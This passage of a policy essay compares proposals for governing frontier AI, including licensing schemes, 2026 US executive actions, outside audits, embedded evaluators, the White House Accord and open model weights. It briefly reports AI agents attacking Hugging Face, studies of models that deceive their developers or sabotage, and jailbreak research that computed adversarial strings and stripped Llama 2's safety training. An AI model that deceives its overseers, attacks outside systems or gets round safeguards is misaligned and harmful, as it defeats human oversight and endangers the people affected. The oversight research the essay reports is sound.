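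Anthropic is less definite about how the government would stop a dangerous model, and offers several options. An agency could act if a developer had not published the required documents, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or lacked time or access. It could also act if either the developer's or the evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, forbid it to release further models until it corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to sue for each remedy and bar it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

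These options are weaker than the rule for aircraft, which need a certificate before they carry passengers. Anthropic's framework does not require an agency to approve each release, and except in extreme cases the ban would apply to the developer's next model rather than the dangerous one. If lawmakers also barred the agency from using its own judgement, government scientists who thought a model was dangerous could do nothing as long as the developer and a qualified evaluator had concluded otherwise.

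OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would have the government test AI models but let the developer decide whether to release them. Developers would have to submit their most capable models for testing before public release to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, once it had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, for example because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

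In May 2023, in testimony that the AI Now Institute quotes, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to take the licence away. He also proposed that models pass specific tests before deployment.

Khan (2026) examined OpenAI's blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, provision by provision in a commentary of the same title for the Institute for Security and Technology. Khan's main objection is that an evaluator who cannot withhold permission does not control anything, so CAISI would work as a well-funded government testing team with a disclosure rule. Publicity and the threat of lawsuits might restrain a company in most cases, but paying damages after a biological attack would not undo it.

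The deadline makes this worse because the rule would be weakest when CAISI had the most models to evaluate. As a hypothetical example, if CAISI could finish ten evaluations a year and five developers each released four models that needed one, ten of the 20 models would reach the public without an evaluation, and their developers would have no findings to publish. Khan reports that a draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. The FDA, which oversees a far wider range of products, had $7.2 billion in 2024. Khan suggests either funding CAISI to keep up or giving it a limited extension when it misses a deadline. Khan also credits OpenAI's design with avoiding a single government censor between companies and the public.

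### Making companies prove their case

Anthropic and OpenAI both limit their schemes to severe risks. Khan points out that OpenAI's idea of safety leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs, the harms behind most existing AI regulation. Those harms are central to the *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023), by the campaign group Accountable Tech with AI Now and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. The three organisations want companies to prove, at every stage of development, that their systems are not harmful and work as advertised. The tests would differ for a tool that detects disease, a system that screens job applicants and a general-purpose language model. Regulators could demand further tests or changes before approval.

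The three groups would also ban some uses of AI, including predictive policing, facial recognition in public spaces and fully automated hiring and firing. They use drug approval as a guide but do not necessarily call for a new agency. They list requests for a new agency among the industry's tactics for delaying accountability, and want officials to start by enforcing existing laws.

Who bears the burden of proof would matter a great deal to claimants at the invented welfare office, where the AI system wrongly refuses 2 per cent of claims. Under ordinary enforcement, claimants or journalists have to notice the pattern, get the data and persuade an official to investigate, often after people have lost money. Under the Zero Trust proposal, the supplier would have to measure the error rate, and show whether it was higher for disabled claimants, before the office refused anyone. The National Telecommunications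 and Information Administration, which advises the US president, quoted the principle with approval in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024).

The AI Now Institute was more cautious a year later. It concluded that FDA-style approval suits particular applications, where a regulator can check whether a product does its job safely, but that identifying every possible harm from the general-purpose models behind them might be impossible. For those models, it suggested looking to financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, and requiring developers at least to document their models and training data. It took no position on whether AI needs a new agency. *Safe before sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute concerned with data and AI in society, instead applies the FDA's approach to general-purpose models. The ethics community is therefore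 divided on whether to require approval for these models, which worry safety researchers most.

The AI Now Institute also wants regulators to test whether AI systems deliver the benefits their makers promise. The FDA accepts dangerous side effects in a drug that treats a deadly disease, but not in one that does nothing. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI proposes making developers show that a model is useful, so an evaluator could measure its dangers without knowing its benefits to society. Drug approval also relies on doctors, who have a duty to act in their patients' interests, while an employer who buys a hiring system has no such duty to job applicants.

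### The public's way in

Two of the safety proposals come from companies that the proposals would regulate, and employees of such companies helped to write the third. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, told the Guardian in April 2026 that an earlier OpenAI paper had "the sounds of wanting more regulatory oversight", while the company had successfully lobbied for a deregulatory administration. The companies' interests are a good reason to look closely at who could hold the companies to account, though those interests don't make their arguments wrong.

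| Proposal | What it covers | Who tests | Can the government stop a release? | The public's way in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Frontier models, if the evidence of danger is strong enough | Left to future standards | Yes, by refusing a licence | Comments on standards, and consumer representatives in the drafting |
| Anthropic | Large developers' models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, for four risks | The developer and an outside evaluator | Possibly, on listed grounds | Published evidence, and civil-society input on which developers the law covers |
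| OpenAI | The most capable models, for severe risks | CAISI | No | Published findings and the developer's response |
| Accountable Tech | Large models and automated decision systems, for ordinary and severe harms | The company, with more tests if regulators ask | Yes, and some uses would be illegal | Public documentation after approval, and lawsuits |

Under these proposals, the public would mostly be informed or consulted. Anthropic's proposal would provide the fullest published evidence, because an outside evaluator could publicly contradict the company being evaluated. Civil society would be consulted at least once a year, but only on which developers the rules should cover. OpenAI proposes no comment period. Khan criticises this omission because US agencies normally have to publish draft rules and consider comments on them, which makes it harder for companies to influence the rules privately.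 Under Accountable Tech's proposal, documentation would be published only after the regulator had approved a system, too late for outsiders to use it to argue against approval.

The AI Now Institute identifies two ways to consult people earlier. Agencies can hold comment periods on draft rules and set up advisory committees that include the communities most at risk.

Under these proposals, the public can seek enforcement only through the courts, mostly after harm has occurred. Anthropic would give developers a fast appeal against an agency's remedies and preserve injured people's right to sue under other laws. It says that complying with the federal scheme should not protect a company from liability. OpenAI also opposes "blanket safe harbors", but Khan notes that OpenAI doesn't say who could sue or what standard of care would apply.

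### The United States in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the United States tried a form of pre-release control without a law setting out how it should work. On 2 June, President Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". He had refused to sign an earlier draft on 21 May, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The final order reduced the period for voluntary government review from 90 days to 30.

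Under President Trump's executive order on AI cybersecurity and frontier models, national security agencies were to build a secret test of models' hacking abilities. Developers could then ask whether an unreleased model qualified for the framework, as Reddy explained in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. Officials had until 1 August to design the framework, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). In the order, the White House expressly disclaimed any authority to require licences or clearance.

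The government intervened before the framework was due. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models, on national security grounds. The next day Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, according to a timeline in the Miami Herald. Access returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Meanwhile, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that under government pressure it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations that officials had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

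The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had in practice created an involuntary approval regime. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* similarly called the framework voluntary "in name only". The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that concern about the lack of transparency was growing by 9 September.

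Outsiders therefore don't know which results bring a model under the scheme, what happens if officials object or whether a developer can appeal. The public also has no visible way to take part, because the government has published no evidence or draft rules to comment on. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* described the action against Anthropic as the "worst version" of licensing, arbitrary and imposed after release. Its writer suspected retaliation, because Anthropic had resisted some military uses of its models and sued the Pentagon in March. This is unproved, but without published criteria the government cannot easily show that it would have treated any other company the same way.

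### Voluntary testing in Britain

Ruberry also reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. Some people in the UK feared that the US government would become the only one to review frontier models. Testing by the UK's AI Security Institute is voluntary, so developers can legally refuse it.

Three months earlier, Anthropic had called for mandatory testing. The two positions are compatible, since a company can reasonably support a rule that binds its competitors too while declining to take a voluntary test alone. But the episode is good evidence for Amodei's own argument that voluntary measures are not enough. It also shows that one country's scheme may do little for people elsewhere. British users have no vote in American elections, and their own government may not be able to examine a model before they start using it.

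### Compute thresholds or rules by use

A compute threshold is easy to apply and spares small developers, but it only roughly indicates danger. The AI Now Institute criticised the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in a 2023 US executive order because it exempted every model then in operation, and because the risks of AI depend heavily on where people use it. The welfare office's system might need a tiny fraction of that computation. Even if the office had built it on a frontier model, Anthropic's and OpenAI's evaluators would test whether that model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, not whether it would wrongly refuse claims.

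Thresholds can also miss dangerous models. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may take less computation to train over time, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually be needed. Anderljung and colleagues point out that users can make a finished model more capable by training it further on specialised data or connecting it to other software. Under Anthropic's proposal, a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply would not be covered until its revenue or spending grew.

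Rules based on how a system is used have the opposite weakness. A regulator can supervise the hospitals or employers in its sector, but someone using a model to design a weapon will not apply for approval. A government could require both kinds of approval, with one authority testing the largest models for catastrophic risks and others checking systems used for benefits, hiring or medicine. The authorities would compete for money and specialists, and companies might present approval for one purpose as proof of safety for another, even though passing a biological weapons test does not show whether a model discriminates.

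### Secret tests and public reasons

Some secrecy is necessary because a published test of hacking ability could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass it. But officials can keep the test questions secret while publishing the rules of the scheme. A commentator in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* called the decision to classify those details "egregious", arguing that the public and AI companies' employees have a right to know how the system works.

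Drug regulation shows that an agency can explain its decisions without publishing everything. Since 2007, US law has required the FDA to share the analysis behind its decisions to approve new drugs, and companies to publish some of their own data. An AI regulator could likewise publish its criteria, its decision and a summary of its reasons. Anthropic would let developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from public reports, but developers would have to state what kind of information they removed, and the evaluator would review whether the removals were appropriate. OpenAI also allows "appropriate redactions" but does not say who would check them. Khan suggests that developers file a complete version confidentially with a regulator, which could settle disputes over what to withhold.

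Secrecy causes another problem for people outside the frontier companies. Anthropic and OpenAI can at least negotiate with officials about a decision they dislike, but customers who lose access to a model, or people an approved model might harm, cannot object usefully if they never learn why the government acted.

### The state as protector or danger

Requiring approval before release means trusting the government with a great deal of power. Amodei doubts that powerful AI can "safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and wants checks on both. This explains the restrictions in Anthropic's framework, including the list of permitted grounds and the role for courts. These restrictions could also prevent an agency from stopping a dangerous model in time. To partly address this, Anthropic would allow emergency measures that lapse unless a court upholds them.

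Those safeguards might not have prevented the June action, because the government used export controls, not an AI approval law. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes the executive order as part of a wider pattern in which the Trump administration governs through broad executive discretion. Officials could bypass even a careful approval law if Congress left them free to use other powers over the same models. Congress would have to restrict those powers too, or at least require officials to give reasons for using them to stop a release.

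For people on whom the government itself uses AI, a different danger is that a licensing agency, even one independent of AI companies, could be reluctant to refuse a system that another part of the government, such as the police or the welfare office, wanted to use. Accountable Tech and its partners address this by proposing bans on predictive policing and public facial recognition, so that no official would have the discretion to allow them.

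## Outside audits and access for independent researchers

An agency that has to approve a model can judge only the evidence it has, and most of that evidence now comes from the developer. AI safety and AI ethics researchers both want people outside the company to check it. In a third-party audit, someone outside the company examines a developer or its models against a stated standard. Much of the outside work on frontier models doesn't meet that definition, because evaluators often have no agreed standard to apply. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, explained in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

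The value of an outside review depends largely on who chooses and pays the reviewers, what they are allowed to see, and who reads their findings.

| Design | Who picks and pays | What the checker may see | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator engaged by the developer | The developer picks, and often pays or supplies computing power | Whatever the contract allows, sometimes including unreleased models | The developer, then the public after redactions |
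| Auditor accredited or appointed by government | The government picks or approves, though the developer may still pay | Whatever the law makes the developer hand over | The regulator, and the public if the law requires it |
| Outsider without permission | The outsider, with money from a university, charity or newspaper | What any customer can see | Everyone |

### An audit nobody commissioned

The best-documented case of an outside audit changing AI products is *Gender Shades* (2018), which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru began without any company's permission. It tested commercial systems from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Existing test collections contained mostly lighter-skinned faces, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries, and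 labelled each face by gender and skin type. Each system misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men but a far larger share of darker-skinned women.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. They also tested Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate, August 2018 |
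|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

Amazon and Kairos, which had not been publicly named, serve as a rough comparison group. In 2018 they still made about as many errors as the named companies had made a year earlier, which suggests that public naming, more than general progress in the field, led the named companies to improve. The evidence is not conclusive, since the named companies were not chosen at random and knew which test they would face again.

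The method works for products that anyone can query, but outsiders who submitted 1,270 fictitious benefit claims to the invented welfare office would probably be committing fraud. To audit that office, someone with legal authority would have to open its files.

### Legal protection for outsiders

Even researchers who test a public product take legal risks. Companies' terms of service often forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which a safety test may require. In 2020 a US federal judge ruled, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, that researchers who planned to test job sites with fictitious profiles would not commit a computer crime merely by breaking the sites' terms. Companies can still close researchers' accounts, as Facebook did in 2021 to New York University researchers who were studying political advertising.

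In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI companies to promise not to sue researchers (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour) if they acted in good faith and followed rules on disclosing what they found. Some companies already ran access programmes for researchers, but the companies chose the participants and could favour those they expected to be friendly. Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent bodies such as universities could vet applicants instead.

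A year later, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, turned to what happens after a researcher finds a flaw. Software companies have long had procedures for receiving reports of security holes, but many AI companies had nothing comparable for other flaws, such as discrimination or leaked personal data. The paper proposes a standard reporting form, disclosure programmes that accept all kinds of flaws, and a centre to pass reports between companies, because a technique that defeats one model's safeguards often defeats another's.

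These proposals serve both AI ethics and AI safety researchers, since the same protection would cover someone measuring racial bias and someone testing whether a model helps with a cyberattack. Publishing a bias result harms only the company, whereas publishing a method for extracting weapons instructions could help an attacker. Disclosure rules therefore matter more for safety research, but a company could use them to delay embarrassing findings. Legislation would also protect researchers more reliably than a company's terms, which the company can change whenever it wants.

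*Outsider Oversight*, by Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), treats legal protection as one part of a larger system. They compared audits in finance, environmental regulation and health, found that an audit's effect depends largely on the institutions around it, and concluded that audits alone were unlikely to hold anyone accountable. They proposed an oversight board to accredit auditors, legal access to the systems being audited, and procedures to make companies respond.

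### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders can examine only what a company has released, and some dangers arise earlier. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, discussed one case in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Apollo argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where staff use a model.

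*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that on 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic's safety practices. Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

Six days later, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned of catastrophic risk, and Joy Buolamwini and Rumman Chowdhury, known for work on algorithmic bias. The signatories wanted evaluators to be financially independent, to keep control of what they write, and to have the same access as senior employees doing comparable work. They also asked for protection against retaliation, published methods and terms, and several evaluating organisations with different expertise.

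In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic had also engaged SecureBio, which works on biological risk, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic had formed a joint business group in December 2025 to bring Claude models to corporate clients. That is hard to reconcile with the forum's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the company.

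OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them published enough of their terms to compare with the forum's conditions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers a six-week study of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months.

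| The forum's condition | The terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| No payment that depends on the findings | Transluce accepts no payment, while OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Access equal to that of senior staff | Transluce sees a handful of models and selected records, and OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Candid one-to-one talks with staff | Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with an employee who is not on an approved list |
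| Redactions only for critical interests such as security or privacy | OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Direct communication with the board | A board committee receives Transluce's unredacted findings |

Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. It is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the board committee will learn what Transluce finds about those models but the public will not. This defeats part of the purpose of inside access, since the dangers of unreleased models were a main reason for seeking it.

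Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such assessments and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's promise. For example, Apollo cannot publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, although Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it.

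That right to report refusals is the strongest part of the arrangement. Transluce will likewise publish which requests for access OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions, which gives readers some idea of what is missing. METR has done similar work at Anthropic, where it read the full version of one of the company's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models and judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria (METR, 2026).

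There is still little evidence that embedded evaluators change what a company does. METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI automating research, then wrote an updated review because it expected Anthropic to revise the text. A revised report is a smaller result than a product that makes far fewer mistakes. Publicity may have more effect. NPR reported that a METR study in November, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, had prompted calls for new regulation. Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedding "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions.

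### How independent are the evaluators?

Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many evaluating organisations share funders, staff and board members with one another and with the industry. Much of their money comes from charities linked to effective altruism. The head of Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, formerly advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. Transluce, one of OpenAI's four assessors, founded and chairs the forum (Transluce, *Governance*), which writes the standard for assessors' independence.

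The AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that its employment check misses people who recently left a company, consulted for it in the past or have a job offer from it. An evaluator who wants to return next year also has a reason to be lenient this year, which a disclosure form does not remove.

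Bak-Coleman gives reasons why evaluators might be lenient but does not show that any particular finding was too lenient. METR's November study counts somewhat against the charge, because it raised worries about a company that had given METR access. The evaluators' shared background probably affects which questions they ask more than how lenient they are. All four of OpenAI's assessors are studying the model's behaviour, its internal workings or the company's monitoring. None has announced a study of whether the model treats benefits claimants fairly.

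### Who should choose the auditor?

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested the effect of changing how auditors are chosen and paid, in an experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally picked and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

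AI auditing has no legal limit to check against and no instrument to measure compliance, both of which helped pollution auditors in Gujarat. Far fewer people are also qualified to examine a frontier model than to sample a chimney's emissions. But auditors in both fields have the same incentive to please whoever hires them, and a government could copy Gujarat's central fund fairly easily by charging AI developers a levy and assigning evaluators itself.

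*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and elsewhere, deals mainly with how deep an audit should go. It proposes that auditors use confidential information to verify companies' safety and security claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. It sets out four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checks meant to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Stating an audit's level would help readers tell a six-week pilot from a thorough audit. The levels could apply whether a company or a government chose the auditor.

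The European Commission's AI Office has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, and summarised it in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Such requirements could lead to accreditation, though much more would be needed before auditors were appointed.

New York City shows how a legal duty to audit can fail. Since July 2023, employers there who use automated tools to select staff have had to commission a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these summaries and found 18. Some of the other employers may not have used such tools, but the law also lets employers judge whether a tool is important enough to their decisions to need an audit. An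 applicant who finds no summary therefore cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a board committee to receive the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

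On 3 December, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI, agreed to hire an external auditor and form their internal teams by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will only "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by that January date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

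The order of these dates is odd, since each company will hire its auditor a month before it must have standards for the auditor to check. The company writes those standards, chooses the auditor and receives the report. OpenAI has presented its November pilots as meeting its commitments under the Accord, so a short study with restricted access may satisfy the Accord.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

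Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own regulator, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind. OpenAI confirmed the work in September, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Nobody has said what it could do to a company that broke its rules.

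The AI authority is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can fine firms and expel them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a public agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. Austin points out that no such agency would oversee the AI authority. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration.

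The power to certify auditors is the most worrying of those planned. Auditors who needed permission to work from a body founded by the companies would have good reason not to offend those companies. In 2002, after the Enron scandal, the United States moved oversight of company auditors from the accounting profession to a board supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission.

Smaller companies fear instead that the authority could become a barrier to entry and shut developers of open models out of standard-setting, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting.

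Published accounts of the Accord and the authority mention no seat for a union, a rights organisation or a group of affected people. They do mention technical nonprofits, which could serve as the Accord's external auditors, and Beth Barnes, who founded METR, is a possible scientific adviser to the authority. These nonprofits are part of civil society, but they would participate as experts, not as representatives chosen by people harmed by AI. By contrast, FINRA's board must have more public members than industry members.

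### Can auditing become a substitute for change?

If Brian Chen of the research institute Data & Society is right, taking part in this kind of oversight might not achieve much. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023) argues that politicians adopted "safe AI" as a slogan because it brings together people who fear extinction and people who object to present harms. Chen thinks this narrows policy to what a bureaucracy can administer, namely standards, reports and audits. The discussion then leaves out constant surveillance and the declining power of workers, which Chen thinks make AI profitable.

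Chen takes a precedent from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. President Truman's administration promised Black Americans safety from "lawless violence" by white mobs. Murakawa argues that this made lawful violence by the state seem legitimate, so reformers ended up improving police procedure while the prisons grew. Chen expects something similar in AI, with activists left to enforce "a routine of technical auditing" on companies while nobody questions the companies' taking of data and labour.

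*Gender Shades* illustrates Chen's criticism. Microsoft's system became much better at classifying darker-skinned women, but a company can correct its errors without asking whether anyone should be scanning faces in the street. More accurate face recognition may even make surveillance more attractive to the police. The criticism applies even more to the Accord, because its auditors will check only whether a company's controls work, not whether the company had a right to the writing and pictures it used for training.

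People who want to stop a practice need evidence, and audits supply it. This is a good answer to Chen, though few audit advocates have addressed it to Chen directly. In June 2020, during protests against police violence, Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition software, and IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition. The protests were probably the immediate cause, but campaigners could by then cite two years of published error rates. Buolamwini, who did much of that research, also campaigned for limits on the technology itself. The AI Evaluator Forum letter, which she signed, calls embedded evaluation a complement to broader oversight, not a replacement.

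This answer works best for outsiders, who choose their own questions. Even an independent evaluator cannot report on the origin of the training data if its contract covers only deception in models. Chen offers a historical analogy but no evidence that AI audits have displaced stronger measures. Still, the contracts of autumn 2026 point in the direction Chen feared. A law could widen those contracts by requiring auditors to examine where data comes from and how the workers who label it are treated. Even then, a legislature would have to decide whether to ban a practice, and an audit would only inform that decision.

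### Open model weights

Some researchers would avoid the need to negotiate for access by having developers publish their models' weights, which are the trained parameters. Anyone could then download, run and alter a model, and the developer couldn't cut off a critic's access by revoking their account.

Outside researchers have used open models to find faults in closed ones. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used open models to calculate strings of characters that made a model ignore its safeguards, which requires access to the weights. Many of the strings also worked on closed models, including OpenAI's and Google's, whose weights the researchers had never seen. The paper also shows the danger of open weights, since a criminal could have done the same calculation.

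Removing safeguards from an open model is easier still. Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, as they reported in *BadLlama*. A company that discovers such misuse of a closed model can close the account and repair the safeguard, but it can do neither once people have their own copies of the model.

Misuse of open models, such as the image generator Stable Diffusion, has already harmed people. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found 3,226 suspected images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public collection of links to images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion. Thiel could examine the collection because it was public, and its maintainers took it down. But people were already using Stable Diffusion to make new abuse images, and nobody could recall the copies of the model they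 had downloaded.

For catastrophic misuse, the evidence is less direct. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that studies should measure how much risk open models add compared with closed models and ordinary internet searches, and found that most had not done so. That year, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the US government to monitor open models but not to restrict them for now. In 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI trained the company's own open model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cyberattacks. It remained less capable than OpenAI's closed o3 model and was only slightly more useful for biology than existing open models.

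Those findings apply to the models of their time. An open model as capable at hacking as Anthropic's more recent Claude Mythos Preview would be more dangerous, and no agency could withdraw it. Developers may be able to reduce the danger by leaving harmful material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text relevant to biological weapons and found that the model resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach it the subject. It could still use such information if someone supplied it in a prompt. Filtering would be harder for cyberattacks, because defenders and ordinary programmers need much of the same knowledge.

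Ethics researchers don't all favour openness either. Widder, Whittaker and Myers West (2024) argue in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* that publishing weights does little to spread power, because a few companies still control the computing power, data and staff needed to build large models. Many developers publish weights without the training data, so outsiders often cannot repeat a search like Thiel's. A benefits claimant also could not learn from open weights how a welfare office had set up its system or what error rate it accepted.

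A developer could let vetted researchers examine a model for some months before publishing the weights, while it could still decide against release. The choice of researchers would matter as much as the choice of embedded evaluators, and perhaps more, because the developer cannot recall the weights if someone raises an objection after publication.

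## Impact assessments, complaints and lawsuits by affected people

Many ethics researchers want people to have a say over the particular AI system that will judge or watch them. Outside auditors can find out what a model does, but they don't represent the people it affects. Before an organisation starts using a system, the main tool is the impact assessment, a written study of whom the system may harm and how the organisation will prevent that harm. Once the system is in use, people need somewhere to complain and a realistic chance of winning in court.

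### How an impact assessment works

The model for AI impact assessments comes largely from environmental law. In the Data & Society report *Assembling Accountability*, Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2021) compared assessments of effects on the environment, human rights, privacy and public finances to work out what a version for AI would need. One of their examples is a 2014 plan by the oil company Anadarko to drill dozens of gas wells on federal land in Wyoming. Consultants hired by the company studied the likely effects on soil, water, wildlife and historic sites, and compared the plan with a smaller one and with no drilling. The Bureau of Land Management, which could have refused a permit, published the study and accepted comments from anyone before it approved the wells.

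The invented welfare office from earlier sections could follow similar steps. It would first describe what its AI system decides, what data it uses, and what officials do with the result. It would then list the people affected, including claimants' children and the caseworkers who have to defend the decisions. It would consult them, preferably before signing a contract, and record the harms they expect. Finally, it would change or drop the plan and publish the assessment with its reasons.

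Consultation matters because assessors have to choose what to measure. Moss and colleagues distinguish an impact, which is a measurement, from a harm, which is what a person experiences. At the welfare office, the impact might be a 2 per cent rate of wrongful refusals, and the harm might be an eviction. Claimants might point out that a refusal corrected within a week does little damage, while one corrected after three months can lead to eviction. The office would then know to measure how long corrections take as well as how often refusals are wrong.

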